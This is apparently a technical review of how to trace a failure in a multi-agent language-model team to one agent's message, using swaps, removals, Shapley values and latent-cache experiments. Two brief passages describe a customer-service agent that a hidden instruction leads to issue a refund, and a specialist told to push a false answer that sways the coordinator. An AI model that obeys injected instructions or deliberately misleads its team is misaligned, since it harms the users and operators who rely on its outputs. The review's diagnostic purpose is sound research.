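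Swapping only part of a message can also produce unnatural values, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves for a simple case. Suppose a normal message is a pair of numbers within a distance of 1 from the origin. The messages (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are both normal, but combining the first number of the first message with the second number of the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside the normal range at a distance of about 1.27. Replacing B's whole cache avoids this problem within B's message. The coordinator could still receive an unusual combination of messages if B's new message concerned one order while A's and C's concerned another, so the best replacement comes from a closely matched run.

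### From an average to one failure

Most experiments on latent messages measure average effects, but a retailer investigating one late order wants to know what caused that particular delay. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates the difference with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that the drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had done so in their individual cases. The court left the first point open only for the highest dose, and found that the women had not established the second.

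In a replay, an agent's messages can raise accuracy on average even though some failures depend on them. Suppose that removing B's messages from 100 runs turns 25 right answers into wrong ones and 5 wrong answers into right ones. B's messages raise accuracy by 20 points on average, but five failures depended on them, and the average doesn't identify which five. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) describes evidence about groups as, at best, indirectly relevant to an individual case.

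Courts usually frame the individual question as a "but for" test. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) gives the example of a man who developed heart inflammation after a vaccination. Under this test, the vaccine caused the inflammation only if he would not have developed it otherwise. Nobody can observe the same man unvaccinated. Vig and colleagues note that a neural network avoids this difficulty because researchers can run it on the same input under any intervention. This is replay's main advantage over evidence from averages, provided the rerun reproduces the original conditions.

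### Four tests for one failure

In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) define two quantities that correspond to different tests. Let $x$ mean that the suspected cause was present and $y$ that the failure happened, with $x'$ and $y'$ for their absence. A subscript marks what the experimenter sets.

$$PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y) \qquad\qquad PS = P(y_x \mid x', y')$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an observed failure would not have happened without the cause. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the cause would produce a failure in a case that had neither the cause nor a failure. Diagnosing a single failure calls for evidence on both, and a check that the replay works.

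1. *The intact replay fails again.* This is the control from the replay procedure. In Tian and Pearl's model, setting a cause to the value it already had must leave the outcome as it was, so a different answer means that the record is incomplete or that chance played a part.

2. *Removal repairs the failure.* The engineer deletes B's message. A right answer is evidence that the failure needed the message, but it doesn't show whether the content or the mere presence of a message was responsible.

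3. *A benign swap repairs the failure.* The engineer substitutes B's message from a similar order that went well. The coordinator still has a message to process, so a right answer points to the content of the original.

4. *The suspect message makes a clean run fail.* The engineer puts B's message from the failed run into a similar successful one. The result should be the same error, "south", rather than any error at all. As a control, another benign message in the same position should leave the run successful.

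The third and fourth tests resemble two of the changes to an agent's history that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, in which investigators repair an error or insert one where none occurred.

A replacement can appear to repair a failure by chance. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns failure into success. A coordinator guessing at random among four warehouses would answer "north" at least once in five attempts about 76% of the time. *CausalFlow* also has a language model write corrections after seeing feedback about the failure, so a replacement might succeed by supplying the answer. An engineer can reduce both risks by fixing the number of swaps beforehand, reporting every result, and using benign messages from orders with different right answers. If the coordinator always chooses the warehouse from the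 borrowed order, it is copying that message, so an occasional "north" isn't a repair.

When the coordinator samples at random, repeated reruns can put limits on PN, the probability that this failure needed B's message. If the coordinator fails in 90% of intact reruns and 30% of reruns without B's message, Tian and Pearl's formulas give a PN between 67% and 78%. If it instead guesses when B's message is missing, and fails in 75% of those reruns, the range falls to between 17% and 28%.

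### Results for specialist B

The table assumes that each result holds up over enough reruns to rule out chance.

| Intact replay fails again | Removal repairs | Benign swap repairs | Clean run fails | What the engineer can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | – | Nothing yet about B |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The failure needed B's content, which can also cause it in a similar run |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The failure needed B's content together with something else in this run |
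| Yes | Yes | No | Either | The problem may be having any message in B's position, or a flaw that the benign messages share |
| Yes | No | Yes | Either | A sound message from B would have prevented the failure |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | B's message can cause this error, but something else was enough to cause it here |
| Yes | No | No | No | These tests give no evidence against B |

The result in the fifth row is quite likely in the warehouse example. The coordinator has no timetables of its own, so removing B's message takes away information it needs to answer "north". The coordinator might still answer "south" because that warehouse has the most stock. An engineer who relied on removal alone would then clear B, even if B's message had been wrong. The swap is more informative here, but only if the borrowed message contains timetable information that applies to the failed order.

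In the third row, the other contributor could be A's message, C's message or the coordinator's instructions. The sixth row might mean that B and C both pointed to "south", so correcting either one alone changed nothing. Testing one message at a time can't divide responsibility between joint causes. That requires changing messages in combination, for example to calculate Shapley values.

### Causing a failure and being at fault

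Even four positive results don't show that B did anything wrong. Suppose the southern carrier leaves on Friday and delivers on Saturday. B's cache represents both times correctly, but the coordinator mistakes the departure time for the delivery time and answers "south". Removing the cache or swapping in a benign one could repair the failure, and inserting the cache could make a similar run fail. The results could be the same if B had misread the timetable.

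To separate these possibilities, the engineer has to keep the information the same and change how the coordinator receives it, for example by giving it the timetable as text. If it still says "south", it probably misunderstands the timetable itself. If it says "north", the problem lies in B's processing or in the transfer through the cache. Transfer problems do occur. In one of Cheng and colleagues' tests, a receiver that answered almost perfectly from text got only 84–86% right from caches of the same facts, and another model couldn't use the relayed caches at all.

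The source of the error may lie further back. *Causal Agent Replay* gives the example of a customer-service agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction, decides to issue a refund, and then issues it. The paper treats the refund as a mechanical consequence of the decision. Similarly, the planner may have asked B only for departure times. The engineer could test this by correcting the planner's message and rerunning the specialists and the coordinator. If the answer became "north", the planner's request would be a cause of the failure, and B would have supplied exactly what the planner asked for. Whether B should have added the delivery times anyway depends on what the retailer expected of it, which a replay can't show.

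## Experiments that change the message between one sender and one receiver

Swapping specialist B's message can help explain a failure only if the coordinator uses the message's content. Several studies tested whether receivers use content by editing the messages sent from one sender to one receiver over many runs. Receivers depended heavily on the content when they had no other source for the information. On standard benchmark questions, which receivers could often answer alone, a message from a different question usually worked about as well as the right one.

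### When the receiver lacks the information

Cheng and colleagues built a task that the receiver couldn't solve alone. For each of 500 questions, the sender read a registry of four entries, each pairing an invented name such as "invyqqz" with an invented signal word such as "zevrlel". The receiver saw one signal word and had to choose which of the four names was paired with it. Software generated new names and signal words for the test, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in training.

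When LatentMAS passed caches between copies of Qwen3-8B, the receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender read a registry that didn't contain the answer, the receiver got 23% to 25% right, which is what guessing would give. Accuracy fell further, to about 11%, when the receiver got another question's cache. In about 65% of those cases, it gave the answer that was right for the other question, compared with 22% when the cache held irrelevant facts. Four other models showed the same pattern, and their accuracy was 61 to 77 points higher with the true cache than with an irrelevant one.

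Cheng and colleagues also rewrote the registries as short paragraphs, in case the list format had made the task too easy. The true cache again gave 100%, and every replacement gave less than 7%. In a further test, they put the registry in the receiver's prompt as text, and the receiver answered every question correctly even with another question's cache.

Gazzaev and colleagues went further and predicted which wrong answer an altered message would produce. Their agents were diffusion language models, which write by revising a partly blank text. In the simplest test, two agents held different parts of a chain of two to four facts. The 2,000 examples came in pairs that had the same receiver's text but differed in one of the sender's facts, and therefore in the right answer. Accuracy was 72.9% with the true message, 8.6% with none and 9.3% with a message from another example. When the researchers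 changed the sender's fact, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of examples and gave the answer that matched the new fact in 72.9%.

A larger model, Dream-7B, gave a cleaner result. One agent knew which of ten slots to look up, and the other had the table of codes. Over 1,024 examples, the receiver was right every time with the true messages and 9.8% of the time without messages. When an entry in the table was changed, the receiver gave the replacement code every time. This test closely resembles putting a suspect message into a clean run and checking for the same error. However, Gazzaev and colleagues trained a small message module for each task, so the result doesn't show that an untrained channel would transfer facts as reliably.

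They also used QASC, a set of science questions with eight options, and gave each agent one of the two facts needed to answer. On 1,000 questions, the receiver got 72.6% right without messages, 80.8% with the true messages and 46.8% with messages swapped in from other questions. The swapped messages probably did this much harm partly because training had encouraged messages to preserve the label of the right option, and every swapped message came from a question with a different right option. They could therefore point the receiver straight to a wrong answer.

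Wrong messages also did harm in *LatentPort* (2026), which transfers a 4-billion-parameter model's internal state to a 9-billion-parameter model that continues the same document. The receiver's prediction error was about 1.99 nats per token with the right state, 2.84 with no state, and 3.18 with the state from another document. Chen and colleagues also found that deleting groups of keys and values from the cache did more damage when the receiver got its input from the cache.

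### When the receiver could answer alone

Zhang and Emu tested LatentMAS with Qwen3 models on ordinary benchmarks, as did Cheng and colleagues. Both studies used school mathematics (GSM8K) and multiple-choice science (ARC-Challenge). Zhang and Emu added competition mathematics (MATH-500), and Cheng and colleagues added medical exam questions (MedQA). The table splits each presence effect into a generic effect followed by a content effect, both in percentage points. The right-hand figures come from the accuracies that Cheng and colleagues report with no cache, another question's cache and the true cache.

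| Benchmark and model | Zhang and Emu | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | −1.00 = −6.17 + 5.17 | −1.60 = −3.12 + 1.52 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | +1.67 = +3.96 − 2.29 | +0.64 = +0.64 + 0.00 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | −0.63 = −2.97 + 2.34 | −7.36 = −7.56 + 0.20 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 0.00 = −1.56 + 1.56 | −0.04 = +0.32 − 0.36 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | +15.00 = +8.33 + 6.67 | – |
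| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | +10.00 = +8.13 + 1.88 | – |
| MedQA, Qwen3-8B | – | +11.00 = +10.60 + 0.40 |

On GSM8K with the 4-billion-parameter model, receiving any message lowered the receiver's score by about 6 points and the right content raised it by about 5, so the channel seemed to make almost no difference overall. Both studies found this pattern, but Cheng and colleagues measured a content effect less than a third as large.

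Their figures are more reliable because their samples were much larger. They ran 500 questions five times for each model and benchmark. Zhang and Emu ran 100 GSM8K questions three times with the smaller model and 60 questions twice with the larger one. For MATH-500, they ran 60 questions once and 40 questions once. The 95% confidence interval for the content effect of 6.67 points runs from 0.42 to 12.50, so the right content could have accounted for almost none of the improvement or nearly all of it.

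Failing to find a difference doesn't show that none exists, so Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the content effect was too small to be a meaningful benefit. Before seeing the results, they chose a limit of 2.8 points in either direction, based on the average gain that LatentMAS's developers had reported over teams that exchange text. The effect fell within that limit for all seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark. Only GSM8K with the smallest model showed a detectable benefit, the 1.52 points in the table. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, a model from another developer, they found no benefit but couldn't establish equivalence. Zhang and Emu used a stricter limit of 1 point, and their intervals were too wide to fit within it.

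When Cheng and colleagues replaced the caches with random numbers that had matching statistics, accuracy on every benchmark fell below 2%. The small effects of the other edits therefore don't mean that those edits failed to reach the receiver.

*Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports a third set of estimates for LatentMAS with Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge, with a presence effect of +4.86 points and a content effect of +0.60. Across the three sets, the presence effect ranges from −7.36 to +4.86 points, while the content effect ranges only from +0.20 to +2.34. Differences in prompts, settings or answer scoring could explain why the presence estimates differ so much. A developer can't assume that a published gain from a latent channel will carry over to another installation, even with the same model.

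Zhang and Emu also compared the sender's message with one that the receiver generated itself using the same amount of computation. On GSM8K with the smaller model, the receiver scored 2.00 points higher with its own message, though the interval for the difference includes zero. The content was useful in this setting, but the receiver may not have needed another agent to produce it.

On MATH-500 with the larger model, the receiver scored 10 points higher with the sender's message than with its own, but only 1.88 points higher than with a message from another question. If these figures are right, a message about the wrong problem helped more than the receiver's own message about the right one. The 10-point difference is four questions out of 40. Its interval of 2.5 to 20 points excludes zero, but the result is odd enough that someone should repeat the experiment before relying on it.

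Changes in the receiver's first word did not reliably predict accuracy. Zhang and Emu found large shifts in the probabilities for that word without any improvement in the final answers, and improvements on MATH-500 with very small shifts. A receiver that reasons at length can start the same way and reach a different conclusion. The measure would probably be more useful for a coordinator whose first word is the name of a warehouse.

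### Receivers trained to use their messages

Du and colleagues tested Interlat on Alfworld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away. The sender gave the receiver the hidden states behind a plan, and the receiver had up to 20 actions to complete the task. Some tasks resembled those in the training data ("seen") and others came from new settings ("unseen"). The published percentages are consistent with three attempts at each of 140 seen and 134 unseen tasks. The table gives success rates for two of the three receivers.

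| Message | Qwen2.5-7B, seen | Qwen2.5-7B, unseen | Qwen2.5-0.5B, seen | Qwen2.5-0.5B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 70.5% | 65.4% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| None | 62.1% | 62.2% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| From another task | 61.4% | 61.9% | 53.6% | 47.0% |
| True, plus covariance-shaped noise | 63.8% | 63.7% | 53.1% | 44.5% |
| White noise | 61.9% | 61.2% | 57.4% | 57.2% |
| Random rotation | 57.9% | 63.7% | 59.0% | 52.0% |
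| Random numbers, matched statistics | 65.7% | 64.9% | 44.5% | 34.3% |

Covariance-shaped noise has the same spread and correlations as real messages, while white noise has neither. Random rotation keeps the average and the correlations but scrambles the vectors' directions.

All three receivers succeeded more often with the true message than with a message from another task, by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points across both sets of tasks. For the 7-billion-parameter model on seen tasks, the difference was about 38 successes in 420 attempts.

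The noise results are irregular. White noise barely affected the smallest model on unseen tasks, even though another task's message lowered its success rate by more than 10 points. Random numbers with the same average and correlations as the true message worked almost as well as that message for the larger model on unseen tasks, but the smaller model did much worse with them than with no message. When the random numbers kept the correlations but had an average of zero, the smaller model's success rate on unseen tasks fell to 13.2%. Stronger noise wasn't always more harmful. The larger model succeeded on 61.0% of unseen tasks with half-strength covariance noise and 63.7% with full-strength noise.

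Du and colleagues interpret the noise results as evidence that receivers rely on the structure of real messages. The results only partly fit that explanation, and some of the drops may reflect how poorly each model handles unfamiliar input.

The comparison with no message may also overstate the benefit of messages, because the receiver had learned to expect one. Du and colleagues trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model to act alone, and it completed 65.7% of seen tasks. Compared with that model, the messages raised the completion rate by about 5 percentage points instead of 8.

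Training probably also strengthened the swap result. It rewarded the receiver when its word probabilities differed between the right message and another task's message, which is close to what the swap later measured. Without this reward, success on seen tasks with true messages fell to 58.8%. Cheng and colleagues distinguish sensitivity that developers train into a receiver from sensitivity in systems such as LatentMAS, which nobody optimised for it. An engineer may therefore learn more from swapping messages in a trained channel, where the receiver is more likely to respond to a change of content.

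Wu and colleagues trained a channel in which the message's content affects the receiver's accuracy even though both models see the same question. The sender drafts an answer and transmits the keys and values from the draft. With Qwen3-8B as the sender and a model with half a billion parameters as the receiver, accuracy on 5,632 general-knowledge questions was 78.0% with the correct message, 36.4% with another question's message, and 37.5% with no message. The receiver had the whole question but wasn't capable enough to answer it, so a receiver can need a message because it lacks ability as well as when it lacks documents.

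In a version with a smaller sender, Wu and colleagues transmitted the cache of the question instead of the draft, and the content effect fell from 28.2 points to 0.1. The receiver already had the question, and the sender's cache of it apparently added nothing the receiver could use. This may also explain why swaps had so little effect on many ordinary benchmarks, where the sender and receiver start from the same question and have similar abilities.

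### Why zeroing can blame the wrong thing

If Cheng and colleagues had only set caches to zero, they would have drawn several wrong conclusions. The table gives accuracy for three of their tests.

| Test | True cache | Another question's cache | No cache | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 74.8% | 64.2% | 60.5% |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | 88.3% | 88.1% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| GSM8K, Mistral-Nemo-12B | 79.2% | 80.3% | – | 1.1% |

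On MedQA, a cache about a different patient worked almost as well as the right one, so the 14.7-point drop from zeroing the cache is weak evidence that the receiver relied on the sender's medical reasoning. Zeros scored 3.7 points below no cache, no cache scored 10.6 points below the other patient's cache, and the other patient's cache scored only 0.4 points below the right one.

The cache probably helped partly by getting the receiver to format its answers correctly. Without a cache, the scoring software couldn't read 554 of 2,500 answers and counted them as wrong. With the true cache, it couldn't read 34. Among the readable answers, the receiver was right about 82% of the time without a cache and 76% with one. The readable answers given without a cache may have come from easier questions, so the cache didn't necessarily make the receiver's medical judgement worse, but there is little sign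 that it improved it.

On ARC-Challenge, receiving a real cache of any kind lowered accuracy. Zeroing the cache raised accuracy by 7.5 points, and removing it helped as much, but another question's cache did as much harm as the correct one. The zeroing result alone would therefore lead to the opposite error, which is to conclude that the sender had misled the receiver. Mistral-Nemo-12B gave almost no correct answers when it received zeros, but did slightly better with another question's cache than with the correct one.

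In the warehouse example, zeroing B's cache might change the answer from "south" to "north" only because the coordinator does better with less material of any kind. In that case, zeroing A's or C's cache could have the same result.

### Comparing LatentMAS, KVComm and C2C

A receiver that needs information still can't use it if the channel fails to deliver it. Cheng and colleagues ran the registry task on three systems, each with Qwen3-8B as the receiver. LatentMAS passes on the whole cache. *KVComm* (Shi, Chiesa and colleagues, 2025) sends the keys and values from only some layers. It selects these layers based on the amount of attention from the question to the sender's text, with a preference for middle layers. Cache-to-Cache (C2C) uses a trained module to convert one model's cache and merge it into a different model's. The table shows averages over three runs of 500 questions.

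| What the receiver gets | LatentMAS | KVComm | C2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True message | 100.0% | 31.6% | 23.0% |
| Another question's message | 11.1% | 22.6% | 22.7% |
| Message with irrelevant facts | 24.3% | 23.8% | 21.3% |
| Zeros | 1.8% | 24.3% | 6.0% |
| Facts as text in the prompt | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

KVComm delivered some of the information. Its true messages beat the swapped ones in every run, but only by about 9 points. Shi and colleagues report much better results on their own tasks, where sending 30% of the layers worked nearly as well as giving one model all the text. The registry may be harder because the receiver has to match invented strings exactly. But Cheng and colleagues chose the layers using examples of the same task, which should have helped KVComm.

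They found no sign that C2C delivered the facts, and a version with ordinary sentences gave the same result. Zeroing C2C's messages still lowered performance by 17 points, so a test with zeros alone would have made the channel appear to work. They tested only one released pair of models, with a larger receiver than in most of C2C's published results.

Wu and colleagues tested a smaller pair of models, and there C2C did improve accuracy, by 12.3 to 15.4 points over the receiver alone on three benchmarks. Replacing each message with the message for a different question changed accuracy by less than half a point, so the trained module seems to help the receiver whatever message it converts. If the module caused a C2C system to fail, swapping messages might change nothing, so the engineer would also need to replace or disable the module.

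The LatentMAS cache includes the sender's prompt as well as its latent steps, so the method's success on the registry doesn't show that the latent steps carried the facts. When Cheng and colleagues used a setting that keeps only the newest latent steps, accuracy fell to about 3.5% with true and swapped caches alike. This suggests that the receiver had been reading the registry from the cached prompt, but the evidence is weak because the receiver also stopped giving readable answers in most cases. Even so, an engineer who swaps only the latent steps in B's cache could leave the timetable information in place.

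### When the message arrives

Gazzaev and colleagues found that whether the same channel helped depended on when it delivered a message. In the task with the table of codes, the second agent had to learn which slot to look up before it could send the code back. Accuracy was 100% when the agents exchanged messages during revision, but only 10.8% when they had a single exchange just before the final answer, barely better than with no messages.

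On the science questions, agents answered 87.8% correctly with one late exchange and 80.8% with four earlier ones. Each agent could interpret its own fact without help, and Gazzaev and colleagues suggest that early messages disrupted that interpretation. The late message may also have helped more because the sender had finished more of its own work. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

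Moving a message to a different time during a replay can create or remove a failure even if its content stays the same. To test content alone, the engineer has to insert the replacement message at the original time.

### From average effects to one failed run

These average effects reveal very little about the cause of a single failure. In Interlat, 29.5% of seen tasks failed with the true message and 38.6% with another task's message. Given these rates, Tian and Pearl's formulas allow any probability from 0% to 100% that a task that failed with the true message would have succeeded with the other one. The true messages might have prevented failures without causing any, or they might have caused every failure that occurred with them while preventing an even larger number.

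Rerunning the failed task gives more direct evidence, but one rerun may not be enough. Cheng and colleagues ran their benchmark tests five times with the same caches and questions, varying only the receiver's random choice of words. The content effect still changed sign between runs in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. If a receiver has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, two unedited runs will give one right answer and one wrong answer 32% of the time.

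The registry results show roughly how much one swap can establish. The receiver depended completely on the cache, yet it gave the other question's answer in only about 65% of swaps, so an engineer who didn't see the expected answer after one swap couldn't conclude that the receiver ignored the message. When the message contained irrelevant facts, the receiver still gave that answer 22% of the time, so the answer is only about three times as likely when the message contains the relevant facts. If an engineer tried messages from three different orders and the outcomes were independent, all three would produce the expected answers about 27% of the time with relevant facts and 1% of the time with irrelevant ones. The rates for a real coordinator could be quite different, so the engineer would first have to measure them on orders where the right answer is known.

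## Experiments that trace a group's answer to one agent

The warehouse coordinator's wrong answer could depend on several specialists' caches together, so an engineer may have to change more than one at a time. Brito and Baquero reran the team with every possible group of specialists and checked which ones the coordinator needed to answer correctly.

### Rerunning every combination of specialists

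The experiment used the 65 HiddenBench questions and the Qwen3-4B model. All the specialists on a question had the same shared facts, and each remaining fact went to only one specialist. Across all the questions there were 253 of these private facts and 253 specialists, an average of one each. Brito and Baquero ran the coordinator with every non-empty subset of specialists, which takes 15 runs for a question with four specialists. They did this once with caches and once with short text messages.

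A specialist counted as essential if leaving it out turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

| | Caches | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers from the full team | 21 of 65 | 16 of 65 |
| Correct answers with an essential specialist | 10 of 21 (48%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Some correct answers therefore depended on one specialist's cache. The two percentages are close and the samples are small, so there is little sign that caches made the team more dependent on individual members than text did. Brito and Baquero also report that leaving out the most influential specialist lowered accuracy by 15.4 percentage points with caches and 10.8 with text. These figures match the same 10 and 7 answers divided by all 65 questions, so the gap between them mostly reflects the team giving more correct answers with caches.

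The 48% figure may also overstate how often the coordinator needed a specialist's evidence. When a question has four specialists, a correct answer has four chances to change. If leaving out any one specialist has a 15% chance of changing the answer for a reason unrelated to the evidence, such as the shorter input, and those chances are independent, about 48% of correct answers will change at least once.

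Such instability is plausible because the questions were hard for this model, which got only 27.7% right with all the evidence in one prompt. In Brito and Baquero's integrity test, dropping one specialist per question barely changed accuracy, so roughly as many answers must have become right as became wrong. The changes can't have come from random sampling, because decoding was deterministic and two repeat runs of the full team gave identical answers. A useful control would keep every specialist and replace one private fact with an irrelevant one.

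Brito and Baquero re-encoded the specialists' material for each subset instead of deleting parts of a recorded cache. The experiment therefore shows what a smaller team would have answered, which is not quite the same as replaying a recorded failure. The difference may be small here because the specialists work in parallel and don't read one another's caches, but it would matter if the original cache contained an error that re-encoding removed.

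Leaving out a specialist also tests the value of having that specialist, rather than the value of the message it sent. For agents that communicate through text, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *The Trace Is the State* that removing an agent shifts the scores of all its possible messages by the same amount, and that more reruns don't reduce this shift. They instead sample other messages the agent could have written and continue the run from each one. In a two-agent team, they ranked messages by running the second agent four times on each. This ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with one based on 16 runs, compared with 0.29 for a model trained to predict the outcomes.

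### A specialist that promotes a false answer

In a further test on 16 of the questions, Brito and Baquero told one specialist to promote a particular wrong answer. The coordinator answered four of the 16 correctly, down from six when all the specialists were honest. On the two questions it newly got wrong, it switched to the promoted answer. It gave the promoted answer on five questions in total.

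Brito and Baquero then used the Shapley value to calculate how much the dishonest specialist contributed to the promoted answer. An agent's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which agents could be added. The dishonest specialist's value averaged 0.297 and was positive on 10 of the 16 questions.

The dishonest specialist's Shapley value of 0.297 is large because it is roughly 95% of the average total for all the specialists, which is 5/16, or about 0.31. This total assumes that a coordinator with no specialists never gives the promoted false answer. The specialists' values on a question then add up to 1 when the full team gives that answer and 0 when it doesn't. The dishonest specialist's value was also positive on at least five questions where the full team did not give the false answer, because its cache led some smaller groups to that answer.

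The signal for general harm was weak. The dishonest specialist lowered accuracy on only three of the 16 questions, and the average loss was 6.2 points, or one question. This fell below the threshold that Brito and Baquero used for broad harm. A specialist can clearly influence which wrong answer the coordinator gives even when it has little measurable effect on how often the coordinator is wrong. For the late order, an engineer should therefore measure how much each message contributed to "south" as well as to an error of any kind.

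In text-based teams, which agents look harmful can also depend on the outcome measured. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced the models behind individual agents in a medical team. Replacing the Specialist agent's model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the team's score on ethical questions by 6 points, more than any other replacement.

With only 16 questions, the size of the dishonest specialist's influence is uncertain. When Brito and Baquero put such a specialist on all 65 questions, the coordinator gave the promoted answer 27 times (42%), compared with 31% in the smaller set.

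### When later messages contain earlier ones

Re-encoding matters much more in a chain such as Zou and colleagues' LatentMAS, where later agents' entries carry the influence of earlier ones.

Suppose the retailer's specialists work in a chain. Specialist A processes the stock lists and passes its cache to B, which adds the timetables and passes everything to C. C adds the closure notices and passes the combined cache to the coordinator. A misreads a stock list and represents the north warehouse as empty. B therefore represents delivery times for only the other three warehouses, and the coordinator answers "south".

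After correcting A's mistake, the engineer can either keep the later entries that B and C originally computed or run B and C again. The table shows what the coordinator might answer under each combination. In the third row, the engineer keeps A's mistaken entries but uses the entries that B and C would have computed after a correct message from A.

| A's entries | B's and C's entries | Coordinator's answer |
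|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Recorded | South |
| Corrected | Recorded | South |
| Recorded | Recomputed after correction | South |
| Corrected | Recomputed after correction | North |

In the second row, the coordinator has the correct stock information for north but no delivery time. In the third, it has the delivery time but still has A's claim that north is empty. It answers correctly only when it has both the correct stock information and the delivery time.

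Let $m$ be A's recorded message and $m'$ the corrected one. Let $D(m)$ be the messages that B and C compute after receiving $m$, and let $y$ be 1 if the coordinator fails and 0 if it answers correctly. The direct effect of the correction holds the later messages at their recorded values, while the total effect recomputes them:

$$\text{direct effect} = y(m', D(m)) - y(m, D(m)) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

$$\text{total effect} = y(m', D(m')) - y(m, D(m)) = 0 - 1 = -1$$

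An engineer who measured only the direct effect would clear A, even though a correct message from A would have prevented the failure. To find out whether A's mistake caused the failure, the engineer needs the total effect. The direct effect is more useful for showing which entries the coordinator relied on, but measuring it can require combinations that would never occur in a normal run. The second row, for example, pairs a full northern warehouse with a timetable that omits that warehouse.

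It might seem that the total effect should equal the direct effect plus the effect that passes through B and C. In this example, both of those are zero. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove a relationship that does hold. Applied to this example, it starts with the effect of changing only the later messages, then subtracts the effect of changing A's message back while keeping the new later messages:

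$$\text{total effect} = \underbrace{[y(m, D(m')) - y(m, D(m))]}_{1-1\,=\,0} - \underbrace{[y(m, D(m')) - y(m', D(m'))]}_{1-0\,=\,1} = -1$$

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested their method on a simulated patient with sepsis, whom a clinician treated with advice from an AI. The treatment failed. They estimated that if the clinician had overridden the AI at one particular step, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of succeeding. About 46% of the override's effect would have come through the clinician's and the AI's later actions, and 54% through the patient's condition. To make these estimates, they needed assumptions about how chance events would have turned out after a different action. In a LatentMAS chain, agents before the last one don't sample at random, so an engineer can calculate their messages for each row directly.

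### Failures with two causes

Replacing messages one at a time can also mislead when two agents send faulty messages. Suppose the three specialists, A, B and C, again work in parallel, and only A and B make mistakes.

If both mistakes are needed to cause the failure, correcting either one prevents it. For example, A might overstate the southern warehouse's stock while B gives a delivery time that is too early. The coordinator chooses that warehouse only if the messages indicate that it has the goods and can deliver them by Friday.

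If either of two mistakes is enough to cause the wrong answer, correcting only one doesn't change the group's answer. For example, A might wrongly represent north as empty while B wrongly represents north's carrier as late. Either mistake would lead the coordinator to reject north and choose south.

A removal score, also called a leave-one-out score, measures how much the outcome changes when the engineer removes one agent's message, which here means replacing it with a sound one. In the case where the failure requires both mistakes, the removal scores for A, B and C are 1, 1 and 0. In the case where either mistake is enough, all three scores are 0, so none of the specialists appears to have contributed to the failure.

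To calculate Shapley values, the engineer also needs the outcome for other combinations. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the coordinator fails when the agents in the group $S$ send their recorded messages and all others send sound ones. For a team $N$ of $n$ agents, agent $i$ has the Shapley value

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

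The term in brackets is the change in the outcome when agent $i$'s recorded message is added to those of group $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the agents in $S$ come before $i$. With three agents, one can easily list the orders and see whose message causes the failure in each.

| Order in which recorded messages return | Failure needs both A and B | Either A or B is enough |
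|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | A |
| A, C, B | B | A |
| C, A, B | B | A |
| B, A, C | A | B |
| B, C, A | A | B |
| C, B, A | A | B |

A and B each bring about the failure in three of the six orders, so the Shapley values for A, B and C are 1/2, 1/2 and 0 in both cases. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) proves a similar result for duplicated lines of reasoning in language model training. Shapley values split credit equally among the duplicates, while removal scores can undervalue them.

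The Shapley values correctly implicate A and B, but they can't show the retailer whether fixing one specialist would be enough. The removal scores can, because they are 1 if correcting either message prevents the failure and 0 if both need correcting. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves more generally that one fixed number per agent can reproduce the value of every group only if the agents' contributions don't interact. An engineer should therefore keep the outcome for each combination as well as the final scores.

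*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that failures in multi-agent systems often have more than one plausible cause. If so, it is risky for a diagnostic tool to report only the agent with the highest score.

Lu and colleagues compared rankings of agents by removal score with rankings by Shapley value, using text-based teams of four to six agents on four benchmarks. The average correlation was between 0.66 and 0.82, depending on how they changed the agents. The correlation was higher when a team had one indispensable member, such as the agent that writes the code in a programming task. On a benchmark of office tasks, where two agents had the same role, it was only 0.10 to 0.50. Most agents there had removal scores near zero because the others could cover for them.

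These scores were averages over many tasks, so the agreement could be better or worse for a single failure. Still, the results suggest that removal scores are a reasonable starting point when each specialist has different evidence, as in the warehouse example, but a poor choice when several agents process the same documents.

### How many reruns are needed

Removal scores for $n$ agents require $n$ reruns and one replay with every message intact. Shapley values require the outcomes for all $2^n$ combinations of agents, including the one with no recorded messages. Testing every single agent and every pair takes far fewer runs, and it would reveal a failure that either of two mistakes was enough to cause. If the coordinator samples at random, the number of repeats multiplies all of these counts.

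| Agents | Intact replay and single changes | With every pair added | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 211 | 1,048,576 |

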